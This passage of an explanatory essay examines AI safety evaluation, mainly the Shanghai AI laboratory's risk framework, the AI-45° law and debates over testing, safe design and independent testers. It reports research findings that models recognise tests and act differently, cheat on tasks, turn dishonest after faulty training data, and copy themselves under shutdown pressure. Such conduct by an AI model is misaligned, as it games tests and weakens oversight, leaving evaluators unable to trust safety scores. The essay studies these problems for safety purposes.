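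The 2025 report does not credit Qiao. It lists Zhou Bowen as scientific director and Lu Chaochao and Shao Jing as technical leads, followed by several dozen contributors. Shao is also last author on SALAD-Bench and PsySafe, which gives some continuity with the earlier papers. The report cites the framework under the names of the two organisations, so the citation is no evidence that Qiao signed it. A senior scientist can support a project without joining it, so the missing credit is weak evidence of Qiao's opinion of the work.

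The 2025 report describes its results as a snapshot that could quickly become outdated, so the laboratory ran new tests. A new version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* followed in February 2026. It lists 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and revises five of the seven risk areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Qiao is not among its 21 authors.

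The update covers remedies in more detail. Extra training made models much harder to manipulate, reducing shifts of opinion by up to 62 per cent. Simple safety reminders helped much less with agents that had picked up bad habits from their stored experience or from tools they had made. The researchers also found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data consisted of faulty examples.

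A new self-replication test is harder to interpret. Agents had to keep a service running while another process kept shutting down copies of it. Many made more copies, but few moved the service somewhere safe. Their instructions made keeping the service available the main goal, so they may have made copies to complete the task rather than to preserve themselves. The published results also cover the models from 2025, not the 13 newer ones.

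Concordia AI has since worked with the Chinese developer Z.AI on a separate framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Shanghai laboratory is not a partner, and the only Qiao among the contributors is Wenbin Qiao of Z.AI, not Yu Qiao.

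## Whether testing is enough: Qiao's view beside those of other speakers

No one at the July 2024 forum is recorded as disagreeing with Qiao's call for more rigorous assessment of large models. The speakers differed over what else safety requires, mostly in separate sessions and without responding to one another.

The case for Qiao's emphasis is strong. A developer who can't tell how dangerous a model is can't sensibly decide whether to release it, how closely to watch it or whether a fix worked. Measurements are also far more useful when people share them. The British government's testers have set successive models similar tasks since 2023, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* can show a change that demonstrations chosen by different companies could not. Models completed fewer than 5 per cent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and later more than 40 per cent.

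Other proposals at the forum also depend on tests. According to Concordia AI, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, asked for risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms. A threshold can only be used if there is a measurement to compare with it.

### Tests or design

Bengio also called for investment in AI that is "safe by design", because current technical methods fall short. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that attackers easily defeat existing safety methods, and wanted secure systems with provable guarantees.

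Safe design means building a system so that a whole class of failure cannot happen. For example, a microwave oven cuts its power when the door opens, so nobody has to test it with every possible meal. A provable guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input of a stated kind.

Passing a test proves much less. Suppose a model answers *n* questions, drawn at random from real use, without one unsafe answer. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time is given by:

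$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A chatbot that answers all 1,000 test questions safely could therefore still fail about 3 times per 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot with a million requests a day would give 3,000 unsafe answers daily. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million test answers, all of them safe. These estimates also assume that the test questions resemble real ones, but attackers look for wording that nobody has tried.

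A defender of testing can reply that a proof covers only what it states, so someone must first define "unsafe" with mathematical precision. That is easy for an oven door but hard for "advice that helps a fraudster", because the same paragraph about forged invoices might help an auditor. Song's other examples, representation control and activation steering, change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. They don't come with a proof of safety, so people still need to test how well they work.

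Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, has moved towards the design side. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he now describes the goal as making safe AI instead of making AI safe, and points to the laboratory's SafeWork research. Logogram doubts that the main SafeWork model, SafeWork-R1, differs much from other models. The laboratory trained it on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then rewarded answers that a computer could check, which is close to how other developers train leading models. That may count as considering safety early, but it is not the kind of guarantee Song had in mind.

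Testing would look sufficient if test scores before release reliably predicted failures afterwards, including failures under attack. The case for design would be much stronger if a system with a proven guarantee did everyday work about as well as ordinary models, or if models with excellent scores kept failing in use.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and genuine conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Singapore company Neo Research tested Chinese models from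 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu and found that their awareness had risen within months from near zero to almost the level of American models.

This matters for safety scores only if models then behave differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that suppressing a model's awareness of a test made covert bad behaviour more common (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025). In a small experiment on one task that tempts models to cheat, peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. Both results suggest that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

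In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved the score in the opposite direction.

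A test score may therefore be too high or too low, and the examiner may not know which, making the error hard to allow for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. A laboratory can find a gap between two test formats, such as the one the fake-alignment study exposed, by running both, but a gap between tests and real use is harder to find before release.

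One reply is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers take recent conversations with identifying details removed, keep the opening of each, and have a new model continue from there. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes using the results to find blind spots in older tests and to inform release decisions. The method should give a better estimate of ordinary failures, but it is less likely to reveal a rare attack or a use that people think of only after the new model is released.

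### How much effort safety should get

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, proposed at the forum that 10 per cent of AI research and development should go to safety and security. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported a share of one third. Wang Yingchun described the Shanghai laboratory's AI-45° law as a roughly one-to-one ratio between progress in capability and progress in safety.

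Zhang and Ji were talking about effort, whereas the AI-45° Law is about results. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper (Yang, Lu and colleagues, December 2024), sets out the law in full. Qiao is not among the paper's four authors, and Concordia AI's account of the forum links the law to Wang and Zhou, not to Qiao.

The paper draws the law as a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Yang and colleagues allow some departure from the line but judge that safety has fallen far behind capability. The red lines, which include AI replicating itself, seeking power or helping to develop weapons, lie far below the 45-degree line. A model that crosses a yellow line would need stricter testing and safeguards.

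Some simple algebra connects the law to the two budgets. Suppose a unit of effort buys *a* units of capability or *b* units of safety, and a developer spends a share *s* of its effort on safety. Equal progress then requires:

$$bs = a(1-s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If safety and capability take equal effort to improve, the developer must spend half its effort on safety. Ji's third is enough if safety takes half as much effort to improve as capability, and Zhang's tenth only if it takes a ninth as much. Real returns won't be this regular, but anyone who accepts both the law and the 10 per cent figure is assuming that safety is much easier to improve than capability.

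The law's weakness is that capability and safety have no common unit. Capability might be a score on mathematics problems and safety a rate of refusals. Rescaling either axis changes the angle of the line. Yang and colleagues offer no conversion between the two, so the law works better as a reminder to balance them than as a rule a regulator could enforce.

Their plan for following the law has three layers of technique, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. Developers first train a model on examples that fit human values, then make its reasoning open to inspection and correction, and finally build systems that can consider what would have happened had they chosen differently. The paper also defines five levels of trustworthy AI, each building on the one before:

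| Level of trustworthiness | What people could rely on |
|---|---|
| Perception | The system interprets its input accurately |
| Reasoning | People can follow and check its steps |
| Decision-making | Its actions, including a robot's, fit human values, and people can intervene |
| Autonomy | It adapts and corrects itself without leaving ethical limits |
| Collaboration | It works openly and reliably with people and other AI systems |

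The paper placed most language models of the time on the first level and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on the second. Logogram finds the sorting of some techniques arbitrary and says the framework identifies useful areas of research but gives no detailed plan. The table supports that criticism because it describes success at each level but not how to measure it.

Yang and colleagues are also critical of testing. They argue that red-teaming cannot cover every threat, and that evaluation frameworks lack the theoretical grounding for a full assessment. Just before the point about frameworks, they complain that safeguards added after training make systems less flexible, and cite six papers, including SALAD-Bench and MM-SafetyBench, that all list Qiao as an author. The papers are probably just examples of work in the area. Qiao had asked for more rigorous methods five months earlier.

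Zhou offered a different picture in July 2026, when he told Fan and Jiang that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he now compares them to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs secure footing. He thinks nobody should ignore danger to reach the summit, or stand still for the sake of safety. The comparison avoids the problem of units but gives little guidance on what to do when there is no secure footing. The laboratory's risk framework is clearer on this, since it tells developers to suspend work on a model in the red zone. The February 2026 edition of the laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* still names the law as a guide.

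Concordia AI's risk monitoring suggests that the industry is not following the line. Its first report, in 2025, tracked the highest risk index that any model had reached. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* puts the rise over a year at 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 for biological risks, 17 for chemical risks and 50 for loss of control. Because this measure records the highest level reached so far, it can never fall, and a single careless developer can raise it. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout, while Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply. Comparing reasoning models with other models is a better test of the law, and the reasoning models were far more capable but only about as safe.

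Concordia AI then reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A developer could therefore look balanced on an average safety score while making no progress on loss of control, the danger that worries Bengio and Zhou most.

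These results don't show which budget is right, because they don't include what each company spent. If companies that spent a tenth of their effort on safety kept loss-of-control risk steady as their models improved, Zhang's figure would look adequate. If companies that spent a third still fell behind, either Ji's figure is too low or a lack of ideas is holding safety back more than a lack of money.

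### Who should do the testing

Developers know their own models best, and more of them now have testing plans. The number of companies with frameworks for managing severe risks more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But a developer that runs its own tests can change how it responds to a bad result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines.

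Wei Kai argued at the forum for outside testers, saying they play a bridging role and provide a public good that lowers the cost of safety for industry. One good set of tests can serve many companies that would otherwise each have to write their own. Wei's institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, runs such tests, so the argument partly serves its own interests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the institute added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register, the institute tests their models in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. If registration is voluntary, a company with a weak model can choose not to register.

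At WAIC in 2026, Bengio called for mandatory safety verification, according to Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published that November by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of legal powers to gain access to models among the gaps in British regulation.

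Chris Meserole's "shared vocabulary" would make it easier to compare different testers' results. Meserole also advised testers to allow for small changes in wording that alter a model's answers, and to compare a model's risk with what a person could already do through a web search. Without that comparison, a tester may call a model dangerous for repeating information already available in any library. The World Internet Conference report to which Qiao contributed goes much further, proposing cross-border early warning with shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Governments may be reluctant to share the most important tests, because good questions about weapons or cyberattacks are sensitive.

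A fairly cheap experiment could help settle who should test models. The developer, Wei's institute and a foreign testing body would each test the same model without seeing the others' results. Close agreement would make developers' own tests more credible. If the developer's results were regularly the most favorable, Wei's case for outside testers would be stronger. If the two outside bodies disagreed with each other, Meserole's common definitions would be the more urgent need.
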